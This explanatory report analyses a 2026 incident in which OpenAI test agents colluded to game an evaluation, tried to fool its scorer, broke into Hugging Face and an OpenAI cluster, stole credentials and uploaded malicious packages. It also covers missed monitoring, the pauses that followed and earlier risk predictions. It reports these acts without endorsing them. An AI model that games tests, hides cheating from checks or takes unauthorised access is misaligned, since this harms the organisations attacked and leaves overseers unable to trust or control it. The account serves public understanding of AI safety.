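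About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within about four hours, agents found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks.

The agents could have submitted these answers, but some had found a published paper about the test, which indicated that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. They looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they took control of servers and obtained passwords and some private data. Wijk and her co-investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding" how the scorer worked (quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*). This effort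 gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained their answers.

The records also show agents questioning what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped for the same reason, but resumed after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and one of them called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

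Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. By then, OpenAI's agents had also gained full control of one of the company's research clusters.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the attack on its own systems, because their agreement with the company excluded both. They took no payment, but they belong to organisations that already worried about loss of control. It is still reassuring that their account matches OpenAI's on the main events, since the company had an obvious interest in playing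 them down.

### Human error

People at OpenAI made the attack possible. In late May, a team there saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company believes the software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make such attacks over 100 times less likely. Training may have made the problem worse, because it had rewarded some agents for complicated forms of cheating.

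A customer of the cloud company Modal was also careless. It had left a service open to anyone on the internet, and the agents ran code through it, according to a statement that Modal's technology chief gave Reuters, reproduced by Willison (2026).

The columnist Parmy Olson thought the way people described the attack hid these failures. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for writing about agent "civilizations" whose members "sacrificed" themselves. Marcus (2026) makes a similar objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* and quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that companies must test them more safely.

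This is the argument that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors made against "digital minds" in 2023, and the July attack is a strong example in its favour. OpenAI chose the training, the test and the safeguards, and a story about rebellious machines makes that easy to forget. But the agents also behaved badly. Before they took the path to an outside server, some had recorded that it was probably forbidden. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, comes close to blaming only the people when he writes that the agents were not really cheating or hacking, but were poorly restricted and followed a logical path.

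### Other incidents

Researchers soon found that OpenAI's agents had been active elsewhere. The agents had left roughly 18,000 messages on the German website they hijacked that spring, some about how to cheat on tests, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. They had also uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a shared code library. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI described these actions as "benign".

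Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four organisations, and Meta disclosed that its agents had broken into one. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes the first three of Anthropic's cases to misconfigured tests. These incidents seem to have been smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. Still, three companies made similar mistakes within months, which suggests the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

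### How the claims of 2023 compare with these events

OpenAI lost track of its agents but did not permanently lose control of them, and staff began stopping the tests once they understood what was happening. Whittaker had said in 2023 that people could always unplug the servers. That was true in July, but people must first notice a reason to do it, and Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had expected people to see such dangers coming in time to change course. OpenAI's staff saw early signs about seven weeks before the attack but did not recognise them as such.

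Hinton's prediction about subgoals has held up well. The agents collected passwords and took over servers without being told to. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and sought access and information that might help the whole group. Brookings wrote in 2025 that AI models "do not do anything unless they are told to by humans". That claim is hard to defend after July, even though the agents' ultimate aim was only to pass a test that people had set.

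The events fit Yudkowsky's prediction of a fatal first failure less well, since OpenAI is changing its training and safeguards in response to this one. The attack does not refute him, because he was writing about machines much smarter than people, and these agents were not that smart. But it shows that serious failures can come before such machines exist.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to The Nation. No one can measure such a percentage. A takeover would also require agents to survive attempts to stop them and to gain power over people, and the agents in July did neither. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

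Lazar and his co-authors correctly predicted that people using AI would do serious harm before AI acting by itself did. Sexual deepfakes and election fraud came well before July 2026, and the deepfakes have hurt far more people than the attack on Hugging Face.

Lazar and colleagues' claim about an unforeseeable scientific advance is less secure. Developers made GPT-4's successors more capable partly through reinforcement learning, a decades-old method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI illustrates its account with a decade-old case of the same kind of cheating, in which a boat-racing program learned to collect points instead of finishing the race. Building the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently took a great deal of engineering but no unforeseeable discovery. However, Lazar and colleagues were writing about AI that could wipe out humanity, which nobody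 has built and which may still require such a discovery.

### Whether the companies stopped

Critics said in 2023 that executives who truly feared extinction would shut down their data centres. In 2026 two major laboratories did stop some of their work.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The halt lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

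On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI also supported a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

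Later that month OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links the pause to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites that summer. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI then abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

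These measures fall far short of the critics' test. Nobody shut down a company's data centres or handed them to a government. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its largest run could resume. By the end of November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz calls "pretty misaligned" in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in September or October, around the time Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

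Still, the pauses were not just for show, since they cost OpenAI money and delayed its research. They also weaken the excuse made in 2023 that no company could stop alone without losing its lead, because OpenAI stopped for two weeks and soon afterwards released one of the world's most capable models. A pause of six months or more might have lost OpenAI its lead, but no company has tried one.

Failing the test does not prove that an executive's warnings were false or dishonest, because someone who expects danger only from later systems could sincerely choose short pauses. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, came closer to what Whittaker had asked for when he left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", though she had been talking about executives.

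### How near the most powerful systems are

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in September that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of AGI. His evidence included its score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science reported that the model scored 62.7% without supporting software designed for OpenAI's models, and that the test's makers do not consider even a perfect score proof of AGI.

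Most specialists expect AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey of a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, after the end of Hinton's range. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

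The panel answered before both the attack on Hugging Face and METR's assessment of Anthropic. The institute itself thinks recent test results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. A distant date for AGI is only partly reassuring, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face fell far short of that definition.

Narayanan and Kapoor offered a rival view of the future in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They thought people could keep control of AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also doubted that a misaligned system would get enough power to cause a catastrophe, because it would first have to perform reliably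 in less important work.

Much of what happened in 2026 fits their view. OpenAI's remedies are mostly the familiar methods they recommended, and these seem to work when the company uses them. But their argument about catastrophe assumes that dangerous behaviour will show up in tests before anyone trusts the system with something important, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company while they were still being tested.
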